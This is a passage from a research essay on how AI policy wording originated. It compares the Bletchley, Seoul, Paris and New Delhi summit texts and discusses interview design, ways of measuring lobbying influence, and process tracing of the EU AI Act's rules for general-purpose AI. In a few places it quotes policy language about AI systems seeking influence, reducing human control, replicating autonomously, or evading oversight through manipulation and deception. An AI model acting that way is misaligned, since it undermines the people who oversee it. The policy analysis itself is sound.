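For Bletchley, the register entry for the Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023) lists a "final version" dated 25 October 2023, a week before the summit. The text is restricted, but the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2023) records that all delegations had approved it by 30 October. The Council of the EU (2024) received the final Seoul texts on 13 May 2024, eight days before the leaders met. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*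 (2025), member states discussed drafts of the Paris statement on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and received the final version on 4 February, six days before the summit.

These dates make guest lists weaker evidence of influence than they look. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that took part in a session at Bletchley on 2 November. Countries had agreed to the declaration the day before, so nothing the companies said in that session could have changed it. A guest list can still suggest who might have seen a draft, since Britain circulated one to attendees before the summit.

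Advisers' publications show what they believed before a government hired them. Ian Hogarth, an investor, published an essay in April 2023 warning about a race towards "God-like AI", and the UK government chose him to chair its AI taskforce that June. The essay doesn't establish that he brought this worry into government, since governments may pick advisers because they already agree with them.

The host's preparatory papers are usually better evidence, because officials wrote them for the same meeting. They are most useful when read alongside a leaked draft, as the history of the term "frontier AI" shows.

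### How "frontier AI" reached Bletchley

Economists have long written about the "technological frontier", so the first use of "frontier" matters less than when people began using it for a class of AI models that might need special treatment. Anthropic wrote about "frontier capabilities" in a March 2023 essay on its approach to safety. A company therefore used the word before the UK government's summit papers did, though Anthropic may not have been the first.

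On 24 May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Two weeks later his government announced a summit on the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". The government could have picked up the word "frontier" from the companies at this meeting, but it may have reached officials some other way.

*Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July, a month after the announcement, so it can't be the published source of the government's use of "frontier", although officials could have seen a draft. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose dangerous capabilities could be enough to pose severe risks to public safety. By September, the government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name is clear evidence that the government had adopted the word, but the word was also common in company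 announcements by then, so the name doesn't show which source influenced the government. One of the paper's lead authors, Jade Leung, then at OpenAI, later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute. Her later job is weak evidence that she had influenced the government's vocabulary earlier.

*Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published on 25 October, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's ...". The UK and the other signatories used the same 11 words in the declaration. They also mentioned foundation models and extended the concern to some narrow AI (systems built for specific tasks).

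This is strong evidence that the host supplied the definition. But the discussion paper came out on the same day as the "final version" of the declaration, so its publication could not have prompted the wording. Both probably came from earlier British drafts.

The British definition also differs from the one in *Frontier AI Regulation* because it depends on matching today's best models rather than on danger. A two-year-old model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but was far less capable than newer models, would be a frontier model only under the paper's definition. The evidence therefore supports a claim that the government adopted a word already current among AI companies and researchers, but not that the declaration took its definition from the paper.

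### What the negotiators changed

In *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) quoted a leaked 16 October draft of the declaration. Britain wanted to finish the wording by 25 October, which left nine days for changes.

| Draft of 16 October | Declaration |
|---|---|
| "most dangerous capabilities" | "most significant capabilities" |
| Narrow AI with "dangerous capabilities" | Narrow AI with "capabilities that cause harm" |
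| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |
| Misuse and control are "the most significant of these risks" | "Substantial risks may arise" from misuse and control |
| AI systems may "seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |

The quoted parts of the draft use "dangerous" four times, but the declaration never uses it. The negotiators kept "catastrophic", so they were apparently willing to say the harm could be enormous. They were less willing to describe an AI system as pursuing influence for itself.

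That last change removed the best clue to a research origin. The discussion paper contains the same ten words as the draft, from "seek" to "control", and attributes the worry to "some experts". Someone who compared the paper only with the published declaration would miss this match. With the draft, the chain of evidence is fairly good: researchers had described AI systems that might seek power, British officials summarised the concern, and the host put their summary into the text it sent to other governments.

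The leak doesn't show who asked for the changes. Journalists quoted selected passages, and whoever leaked the draft may have had a motive. But Milligan and Deutsch report that the European Commission wanted the summit's approach to fit its own AI legislation, including on the possibility of losing control of advanced systems. European officials were negotiating the AI Act at the same time, so wording on control could have moved from either text to the other.

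CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* lists "rogue AI" among the four main categories of risk that delegates discussed at Bletchley, so the softer language doesn't mean they had lost interest in the subject.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Three more summits followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Seoul produced two main texts in May 2024. The UK government published the leaders' declaration as *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The ministers' text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is longer. The counts below for Paris use the version in the Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), circulated three days before the summit. The counts for New Delhi use the final declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026).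 All counts exclude titles and headings.

| Word | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frontier | 8 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| safety | 12 | 8 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| risk or risks | 18 | 4 | 22 | 1 | 0 |

The texts' different lengths can't explain the zero counts. Olson's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* puts the final Paris statement at 799 words, more than half the length of the Bletchley text.

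Each counted use of a term still needs to be read in context. One of the ministers' 20 uses of "safety" is in "social safety nets". Two of the four uses in the Paris statement are in a sentence commending the earlier summits, and the only risks mentioned in the statement are those to "information integrity". The statement also contains "align", but in a promise to coordinate governance efforts, not in the sense of aligning AI systems with human intent.

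The ministers in Seoul used the most specific language of the series. They wrote about "severe risks" from models that might evade human oversight through "manipulation and deception". They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Transformer's *Leaked*, which reproduced a Paris draft of 30 January, noted that the thresholds were missing.

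The standard phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" lasted longer. It appears in both Seoul texts and in Paris, but became "secure, trustworthy and robust" in New Delhi.

### Host, government or advisers?

A change of host is the explanation that best fits the break between Seoul and Paris. Britain ran the first summit and co-chaired the second with South Korea, and safety terms were prominent at both. France and India co-chaired the third. Both had accepted these terms when they signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, but they organised the Paris summit around other subjects.

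The change of government in Washington came too late to explain the Paris summit's wider agenda. According to the Council of the EU's *AI Action Summit* (2024), a paper from France, groups had worked since June 2024 on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and governance. Donald Trump won the presidential election that November and took office in January. His administration might have affected the final weeks of drafting, when successive drafts became less ambitious on human rights, jobs, the environment and global governance, according to Hersey's *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* (2025). Even if these changes were concessions to Washington, they didn't secure its support. Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* records that neither the United States nor Britain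 signed.

Advisers changed along with the host, so their effect is hard to separate from the host's. President Emmanuel Macron put Anne Bouverot in charge of preparing the Paris summit, and Transformer quoted her dismissing catastrophic risks as "science fiction". She may have steered the declaration away from those risks, or Macron may have chosen her because he already wanted a different kind of summit.

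The choice of host explains less about the wording of the New Delhi declaration, because Indian organisers kept using the word "safe" while preparing for the summit. The Press Information Bureau's *Chennai to Host Key Pre-Summit Event on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) announced a meeting for that December. According to IIT Madras, an official from India's AI programme said at the meeting that the "Safe & Trusted AI" working group's discussions would feed into the leaders' declaration, but the corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI".

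The word was no longer in the text by 10 February 2026. The revised text in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) matches the final one except for the list of endorsers and small corrections. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) reports that a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons" during negotiations. It suggests "external pressure" but doesn't say where that pressure came from. DGA, a consultancy, doesn't explain how it knows this.

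The United States is an obvious candidate, since it endorsed this statement but not the Paris one, and its delegation opposed global governance of AI. But India might have dropped the word in advance to make agreement easier. Britain had also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so the United States was not alone in preferring "security".

Even a large change in vocabulary need not have any of these causes. The leaders and ministers in Seoul met within a day of each other, with the same hosts and governments in office, yet the ministers used "frontier" 13 times and the leaders twice. The ministers' text was longer and went into more detail about safety. When comparing summits, it is better to compare similar kinds of document before looking for a political explanation.

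### What a missing term shows

The disappearance of "frontier AI" from later declarations is weak evidence about where Bletchley's negotiators got the term. Negotiators in Paris could have dropped it whether it came from researchers, companies or British officials. At most, its absence suggests that its use depended on the host wanting it, and that it had not become standard diplomatic language like "trustworthy".

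A term can also disappear from the main declaration but remain in use elsewhere. In New Delhi, AI companies signed the "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", which DGA Group describes as covering data on AI's economic effects and the testing of models in more languages. These commitments had little to do with catastrophic risk. By then, California's legislators had put "frontier" into law with much of its earlier safety meaning.

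The people involved can disagree about whether the idea disappeared. CEPA's *AI Summitry* contrasts Bletchley's warnings with New Delhi's emphasis on growth, while Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* finds that safety was still part of the discussions. Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI, appeared in a podcast episode meant to rebut the claim that India had left safety behind (Singh and Ravindran, 2026, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*). He has an interest in defending the summit, but a word's absence from the declaration doesn't prove him wrong about the work around it.

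### Why methods for treaties don't transfer well

Text matching can work very well on international agreements. Allee and Elsig (2019), in *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?*, compared several hundred trade agreements and found that most copied the majority of their content word for word from an earlier one. At least 100 took 80% or more of their content from a single treaty, and many of those took 95% or more. Governments with little capacity to draft their own texts copied the most, as did powerful states that wanted to spread their preferred rules.

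Copied text is easier to identify in trade agreements than in summit declarations. Trade agreements are long and cover recurring subjects, and negotiators often start from a template. Copying 80% of a 50,000-word treaty leaves 40,000 words of evidence. A summit declaration has perhaps a thousand words, and many of the phrases it shares with other declarations are courtesies, such as welcoming the work of the United Nations or the OECD.

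Even when a declaration borrows wording from another document, there is little matching text to find. The Bletchley definition shares 11 words with the British discussion paper, which would be too few to pass the filter that Wilkerson and colleagues used unless the documents had other long matches.

Short but unusual phrases are more useful. In Seoul, the ministers listed "autonomous replication and adaptation" among the dangers of frontier AI. Researchers at ARC Evals had used the same phrase in 2023 for an AI agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new circumstances. Britain's taskforce had named ARC Evals as a partner that September, and Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit. This is good evidence that the researchers used the phrase first and the ministers adopted it, and the taskforce's partnership with ARC Evals is a plausible route. The route is less certain because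 AI companies had also begun to include autonomous replication in their safety policies, and British officials were talking to them too.

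## Interviews and participants' accounts

When the documents don't show where a phrase came from, the obvious next step is to ask the people involved. The official who put "autonomous replication and adaptation" into the Seoul ministers' statement, for example, may well remember its source. But almost everyone who could answer has a reason to prefer one answer to another.

### What interviews can reach

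Interviews are often the only way to learn about unrecorded meetings, discarded drafts and what a drafter had read. Someone who gets an idea from a podcast or a friend has little reason to record where it came from.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how North Carolina formed its AI policy, combined 31 documents with two waves of interviews lasting 30 to 45 minutes each. The documents recorded what officials had decided but rarely the limits they worked under, such as too few staff or uncertainty about the law. The researchers learned about those limits from the first interviews, then went back to the documents and found traces of them. Someone tracing a clause could also use interviews to guide a document search, for example by looking for the date and guest list of a workshop that an interviewee mentioned.

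Interviews could also help establish whether the British government picked up the word "frontier" from AI companies in May 2023. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* (2025) describes a meeting that month in the cabinet room between Rishi Sunak, his officials and the heads of the companies. Any of them could say whether the word came up, though they would be recalling a single word from more than three years ago.

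Interviews with officials are hard to get. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state committee reports, used none for this reason, and its researchers accept that the policymakers' personal views "remain unknown".

### Designing the interviews

The best way to choose interviewees is to start from one clause and list the people who dealt with it in their jobs. For example, SB 53's clause on deceptive models became much narrower between July and September 2025, and the public file doesn't show who asked for the change. The people to ask include Senator Wiener's staff, the bill's sponsors, the committee's analyst, the legislature's lawyers, the governor's office, the AI companies and the business groups that opposed the bill. Opponents are useful because they have no wish to flatter the bill's supporters. Lawyers and civil servants usually have less at stake than politicians, and they may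 have kept the drafts.

Many studies use snowball sampling instead, in which each interviewee suggests others. *Regulating Reality* (2025), on the governance of AI-generated media, recruited its ten policymakers this way. Officials may be more willing to talk to someone a colleague has recommended, but colleagues tend to share a version of events, so ten interviews may provide far fewer than ten independent accounts. Similarly, the 13 participants in the 2025 workshop behind *Interactive AI and Human Behavior*, four of them from regulators, seldom disagreed. The organisers thought this was partly because most participants worked on AI safety or critical theory rather than building AI tools.

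The order of the questions matters too. For the deception clause, an interviewer might ask:

1. How did this clause come about, and what problem was it meant to solve?
2. Who wrote the first version, and what did it say?
3. What had you read or heard about the problem by then?
4. Who asked for changes, and when?
5. Did you know the paper by Meinke and colleagues on scheming models?

The question about the paper comes last because a polite interviewee who hears its title first may just agree that it was important. A drafter's mention of the paper in answer to the third question is much better evidence than a "yes" to the fifth. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation and design and had them explore a network of citations as one of their tasks. Such a network might help drafters remember more, but it would also show them dozens of possible sources at once,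 so an interviewer who wants to find the real one should show it only at the end.

For each important answer, the interviewer should ask for a dated record, such as an email, a calendar entry or a draft with tracked changes. Some people who follow a law closely publish dated records, as Risto Uuk did with his chronology of the EU's rules on general-purpose AI.

If a researcher says that she briefed an official, the interviewer should ask the official about the clause without mentioning her. The claim becomes much stronger if the official names her unprompted and dates the briefing to the same month as she did. Even then, the two may have compared memories. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an event in November 2025 that invited people to reflect on the two years since the Bletchley summit. The speakers and panellists included Jade Leung, by then the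 prime minister's AI adviser, and Henry de Zoete, who had advised an earlier prime minister on AI. Both would be excellent people to interview about the summit, but their accounts may no longer be independent.

Sometimes the researcher and the official are the same person, so there may be no message from researcher to drafter to find. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites records, released under the Freedom of Information Act, which show that Jason Matheny, then a White House official, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank Matheny had founded. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Buchanan told the newspaper that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The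 records are good evidence of access, but, as the article acknowledges, they don't show that the think tank or its donors chose his policies.

Interviewees often want anonymity. *Two Means to an End Goal* left out its participants' occupations so that they could speak freely. If a study of a clause's origins did the same, readers couldn't tell a drafter from a bystander. Giving each person's role but not their name is a reasonable compromise, unless only one person held that role.

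### Who gains from which answer

Advocates and institutes that depend on donations gain by claiming influence, so their accounts tend to exaggerate the importance of research. Officials usually want to appear independent, so their accounts tend to understate it. Critics of a law also have a reason to exaggerate, because saying that outsiders wrote the law can discredit it. An advocate and a critic may therefore agree that a think tank was powerful when it wasn't.

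Participants can also understate their influence. Dür (2008) notes in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* that lobby groups sometimes do this so that rivals don't organise against them. In European trade policy, campaigning organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the campaigners' power.

People also misremember without meaning to. They fill gaps with what they learned later and turn unconnected events into a story. An official who worked on Executive Order 14110 in 2023 has since had three years to read about loss of control, and may now wrongly remember knowing the research at the time. These errors tend to favour claims that a clause originated in a paper, because "we read the paper and then wrote the clause" is a better story than a confused series of meetings and half-read emails.

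The most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's interest. If an advocate says that a clause was already in the draft when her organisation first saw it, she is probably telling the truth, because she is giving up credit for the clause.

### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists have faced the same problem with lobbying for decades. Dür compared three methods:

| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
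|---|---|---|
| Process tracing | Reconstructs the steps from a group's proposal to the decision | Misses influence when a step left no evidence |
| Attributed influence | Asks groups, their rivals or expert observers who had influence | Measures reputation |
| Preference attainment | Compares the decision with what each group wanted | Credits groups that got their way for other reasons |

Interviews are most common in process tracing, because researchers can put rival explanations to the people involved. Dür warns against relying on whoever is easiest to reach. In EU studies, these are often Commission officials in Brussels, who may have a stake in one version of events.

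It can also be unclear how much influence is enough to count. In one case Dür discusses, an oil companies' forum helped to defeat a plan for a European fund to compensate victims of oil spills. The case study still rated the forum as not very influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür thought a group that got what it wanted should count as highly influential. The same disagreement could easily arise over a safety institute that changed one definition in a long law, so a researcher should decide what would count as influence before starting the interviews.

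Surveys of attributed influence are simpler to run and can cover every route of influence at once, including campaigns aimed at the public. But the experts who answer them may just repeat the findings of earlier studies or common beliefs, such as that big companies are powerful.

Preference attainment can detect influence that happened in secret. In one version, the score is the distance a decision moved towards a group's ideal:

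score = |ideal − starting position| − |ideal − final position|

Suppose a bill first gives developers 30 days to report an incident, a safety institute wants 3 days, and the final law allows 15. The institute scores |3 − 30| − |3 − 15| = 27 − 12 = 15. Any other group that wanted 3 days would also score 15, even if it had never spoken to a legislator. A trade association that wanted 60 days would score |60 − 30| − |60 − 15| = 30 − 45 = −15, although its lobbying might be the only reason the final deadline wasn't 3 days.

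Dür expected process tracing to underestimate influence and preference attainment to overestimate it, so he suggested combining methods. In one existing combination, researchers ask a group about its own influence, ask other key players about that group, and then check both answers by process tracing. This suits origin claims well, though Dür points out that it takes more work and that researchers must still decide what to do when the answers conflict.

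Any of these methods can miss early influence, because a group that shaped a proposal before it was published may have no reason to lobby afterwards. Interviews about a bill should therefore cover the months before its introduction, when there is often no public record.

### RAND and Executive Order 14110

The best-documented dispute of this kind in AI policy concerns RAND, a US research organisation that Matheny has led since leaving the White House. In a September 2024 letter, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, claimed that RAND had "an outsized role" in drafting the executive order, particularly Section 4, which contains the reporting duty and compute threshold (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

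The letter brings together several accounts of RAND's part in the order:

- **Matheny** said that RAND had helped the White House to draft it, a few days before the president signed.
- **A RAND spokesperson** later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.
- **Politico** reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts.

Cruz opposed the order and wanted to show that outsiders had written it. By the time RAND's spokesperson commented, RAND had reason to play down its role, so its admission that it had made recommendations is quite strong evidence. RAND's ideas probably reached the people working on the order, but whether RAND wrote any of the final text remains in dispute.

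Cruz also wrote that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. This is preference attainment, but the letter doesn't list the recommendations, so a reader can't tell how specific they were. Alstott testified only about six weeks before the signing, so if RAND was already helping with the order, he might have been recommending things he knew were in the draft. Other organisations could also find their own proposals in the order, as the Carnegie Endowment's writer did with the rule on disclosing training runs.

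RAND's written drafts would settle much of this. If one of them contained the compute threshold before any White House draft did, the claim that this clause came from RAND would be very strong. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role and identify everyone who had worked on the order. An interviewer would need to ask White House staff the same questions, starting with who first proposed the threshold.

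### What GovAI and Whittlestone claim

GovAI calls 2025 its "most active year to date" for policy engagement. Its spending nearly doubled that year to $11.9 million, and its donors include Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. GovAI therefore has an incentive to appear influential, but it mostly reports its activities and doesn't claim to have written a particular clause of any law.

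GovAI's most specific claim is that Markus Anderljung helped to draft the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models as a vice-chair. Official records can confirm that he held the post. To show that GovAI's research shaped the code, a researcher would also need successive drafts, dated comments from Anderljung, and accounts from other chairs who were asked about the relevant passage before hearing his name. GovAI also reports that its staff gave expert opinions on the scope of the AI Act through the Commission's research centre. To check whether these had any influence, a researcher would need the opinions and the Commission's drafts from before and after it received them.

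Other activities in the report are weaker leads. GovAI held a closed reception on safety frameworks in Paris on 7 February 2025, just before the summit, but EU member states had received the final version of the summit statement three days earlier. GovAI also advised AI companies on their safety frameworks. This advice could have influenced law indirectly, since California later required the largest developers to have such frameworks, but advice given in 2025 can't explain why companies adopted them in 2023.

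Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wrote the 2025 opinion article *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. She recommends persuading more people that AI safety matters, proposing policies that also serve governments' other goals, and preparing plans for when interest returns. The article is evidence of how one adviser thinks the work should be done, but she doesn't credit any law to her think tank in it.

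Whittlestone's examples of policies with a second purpose show how an honest official could give a misleading answer. They include preparing for AI-related crises and improving governments' ability to monitor AI, and she insists that the other benefits must be genuine. A minister who adopted such a policy for national security might truthfully say that AI safety had nothing to do with it, even if a safety researcher had designed it. An interviewer would learn more by asking who first proposed the policy. A dated proposal from a think tank and a matching account from the official who received it would support the link between the research and the policy.

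### Press accounts from 2023

Press coverage of the Bletchley summit often placed safety advocates close to the government. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) mentions Sunak's June announcement of the summit alongside the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, which hundreds of scientists and executives had signed. The timing suggests a link, but a government that was already worried could have planned a summit without the statement. A briefing to Sunak that cited the statement while recommending a summit would be much better evidence.

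In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, reported criticism of the summit's "narrow cast list". Gill was writing a week before the summit, when the declaration's wording was already close to final. To find out whether a narrow group had shaped the text, a researcher would need to know who had seen the drafts.

In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) summarised a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks in Washington. Payroll records could confirm the funding. Lazzaro also wrote that the fellows were "directly influencing AI policy". Showing that would take evidence about particular texts, such as a memo in which a fellow proposed a clause before it appeared in a bill.

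Her article and Cruz's letter both rely on Politico's reporting, so neither independently confirms it. The Washington Examiner's records are more useful for checking it because they came from the government.

### Studying the people who receive the ideas

Researchers have studied AI safety advocates more closely than the officials those advocates hope to persuade. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions to see how the field forms and spreads its ideas. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". Its members share ideas from effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future.

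This community is narrower than the one Belfield described, which makes it more useful for tracing. The study also suggests places to look for an idea before it appears in a formal paper. But it was designed to examine how the community develops and maintains itself. Ahmed and colleagues argue that members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations ensure "continued input into global discourse about AI". Legislators can ignore that input, so finding out whether they used it would take evidence from their side. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study in depth the rival "AI ethics" community, which concentrates on AI's present harms, so their work can't show which of the two communities a government listened to.

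*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who disagreed about important questions more than an outsider might expect. So if an official says "the AI safety people" recommended something, the interviewer should ask which people.

Public comments on regulation have the same gap. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly studied the supply of evidence to US agencies, and suggest more research on regulators' demand for it.

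Some recent studies have interviewed policymakers, but mainly about subjects other than how research influenced AI laws. *Regulating Reality* asked ten policymakers, six from North America and four from Europe, about AI-generated media and ways to disclose it. Its other 13 interviewees came from industry, civil society and the media. The 14 experts in *Two Means to an End Goal* discussed how to explain and contest automated decisions. No published study appears to have asked the drafters of an AI law, clause by clause, where they got their ideas.

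The North Carolina study is the most promising model for an interview study, because its researchers followed state policy before and after the state released its AI plan. An interviewer who spoke to legislative staff while a bill was still changing, and again after it passed, would have a record of what the staff said about a clause before anyone knew its final wording.

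## Process tracing: the general-purpose AI rules in the EU AI Act

An interview, an early draft or a shared phrase usually supports only one step of an origin claim. Process tracing combines such evidence about a single case. The researcher lists the steps that each rival explanation requires, works out what trace each step should have left, and looks for those traces.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models are a good case to try it on. The Commission's original proposal did not contain them, dated drafts show how they developed over the next two years, and people who followed the process closely disagree about the cause. There are four main explanations:

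| Explanation | Steps it requires | Traces to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates persuaded lawmakers | Advocates raised the problem, and drafters heard them and changed the text as a result | Dated submissions, records of meetings, changes that follow the advice |
| ChatGPT shocked lawmakers into acting | Lawmakers overlooked general-purpose AI until ChatGPT came out, then responded | No mention in drafts before ChatGPT, and new rules soon after |
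| Companies lobbied for the rules they wanted | Companies made specific demands, reached decision-makers and got changes | Position papers, records of meetings, changes that match the demands |
| The Act's own logic required the rules | Drafters found that a law organised by purpose could not handle models with many purposes | People with no link to AI safety pointing out the same gap |

### Four tests

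Traces differ in how much they prove. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) distinguishes four tests, based on whether the explanation could be true without the trace and whether the trace would be enough to establish the explanation.

One claim about the AI Act is that a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, led the Council's presidency to address general-purpose AI. The institute warned in August 2021 that the proposal did not deal with the subject. The presidency, which a different member state holds every six months, addressed it in a draft that November.

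| Test | Example | Effect of passing | Effect of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | An official who worked on the draft had attended one of the institute's events | Makes the claim slightly more likely | Makes it slightly less likely |
| Hoop | The institute sent its warning before officials wrote the draft | Keeps the claim in contention | Rules it out |
| Smoking gun | An official's email attaches the warning and proposes the change in response | Confirms the claim | Weakens it somewhat |
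| Doubly decisive | A complete drafting record shows who proposed the change and why | Confirms the claim and rules out its rivals | Rules it out |

A claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but many false claims pass too, because plenty of organisations send warnings that nobody reads. Finding a smoking gun is very strong evidence for a claim, but failing to find one does little to refute it, because most officials who take an idea from a paper never write an email about it.

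Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly. A hoop test on dates, for instance, is only as reliable as the dates. If the institute had shown officials a copy of its warning in September but not sent it until December, the claim would fail the test even though it was true. Doubly decisive evidence is rare in lawmaking because few drafting records are complete.

In a 2019 addendum, Collier added that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. This matters for the AI Act because ChatGPT could have made politicians receptive to a warning they had already heard, so evidence that ChatGPT mattered isn't automatically evidence against the advocates' influence.

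### Putting numbers on the evidence

Some political scientists replace the four tests with a version of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × ...

The prior odds are how likely the claim seemed before the researcher saw the evidence. Each likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if the rival is true. The formula compares explanations that can't both be true, so the rival here must be that the presidency would have made the change without the institute's warning.

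Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. The other figures are also invented:

- **The date of the warning (hoop).** If the claim is true, the warning must have come first, so the probability is 1. If the claim is false, the warning might still have come first, with a probability of perhaps 0.8. The ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25.
- **The official's email (smoking gun).** If the claim is true, there might be a 40% chance that such an email exists and the researcher finds it. If the claim is false, the chance might be 5%, because an official could attach the warning to support a change that colleagues had already planned. The ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8.

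The posterior odds are 1/3 × 1.25 × 8 ≈ 3.33, which is a probability of 3.33/4.33 ≈ 0.77.

No such email is public. With only the date as evidence, the odds are 1/3 × 1.25 ≈ 0.42 and the probability is 0.29, barely above the initial 0.25. If the researcher searched the presidency's complete files and found no email, that would count against the claim, with a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.95 ≈ 0.63, and the probability would fall to 0.21.

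Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one takes into account the evidence already counted. Suppose one former official supplied both the date and the email, and anyone who produced the email would also have vouched for the date. The date then adds no evidence beyond the email, and the probability falls from 0.77 to 0.73.

The error is larger when both pieces of evidence are strong. A second smoking gun with a likelihood ratio of 8, such as an interview in which an official describes the same events, would raise the probability from 0.77 to 0.96. But if the interviewee turns out to have written the email, the interview mostly repeats it, so the second ratio is close to 1 and the probability falls back to about 0.77.

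### Do the numbers mean anything?

The result depends heavily on guesses. With the same evidence, someone who starts at even odds ends at a probability of 0.91, and someone who starts at odds of 1 to 9 ends at 0.53.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), who support the method, concede in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* that "probabilities cannot be unambiguously specified" in this kind of research. They argue that writing the probabilities down is still useful because it shows exactly where two scholars disagree. To demonstrate, they reanalyzed an earlier study by Fairfield of how governments tax economic elites, replacing its process-tracing tests with an explicit Bayesian analysis.

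Zaks (2021), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, challenged supporters' strong claims for Bayesian process tracing, objecting that they had not given complete instructions for using it and had said too little about what happens when it goes wrong. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield replied in *Understanding Bayesianism* (2021) that the method was in much better shape than its critics thought, and tried to clarify matters such as how to compare more than two hypotheses. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, recommended Fairfield and Charman's book even to researchers who would rather use Bayesian logic without explicit numbers. He isn't a neutral reviewer, since he wrote the 2021 reply with them, but this claim is modest and seems right.

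For origin claims, the numbers are more useful for showing where people disagree than for settling the disagreement. If one person assigns the email a value of 8 and another assigns it 2, they disagree about how often officials attach outside papers to changes they have already planned, which they could investigate by looking at other files. It would be misleading to publish 0.77 as if someone had measured it.

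### How the rules developed

Most of the dates and summaries below come from *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that applied process tracing to successive drafts of the Act.

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian presidency's draft | The Act does not apply automatically, but only if the AI has a purpose that the Act covers or becomes part of a system that it covers |
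| June 2022 | French presidency's draft | Some of the requirements for high-risk AI apply, unless the provider explicitly excludes all high-risk uses |
| 6 December 2022 | Council's position | Providers have duties, but a later act will settle the details |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament's position | Providers of "foundation models" must assess risks, test their models and document them |
| 9 December 2023 | Final deal | All GPAI models face basic duties, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and models with "systemic risk" face stricter ones |

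Parliament took the term "foundation model" from Stanford researchers, who introduced it in August 2021 and later proposed a similar two-tier scheme. The final text went back to "general-purpose AI".

### ChatGPT came too late to start the process

Many accounts of these rules begin with ChatGPT. In a collection of AI definitions for Aspen Digital, Lenhart, Adams and colleagues write that EU policymakers "suddenly" had to fit such tools into a law designed for narrower ones. Silicon Continent's critical article *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* goes further and describes lawmakers as having "bolted" a new section on general-purpose models onto a nearly finished law.

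OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The Slovenian draft had mentioned general-purpose AI a year earlier, the French draft had proposed duties for its providers in June 2022, and the text that became the Council's position dates from five days before the release. The claim that ChatGPT first made the EU consider regulating general-purpose AI therefore fails a hoop test.

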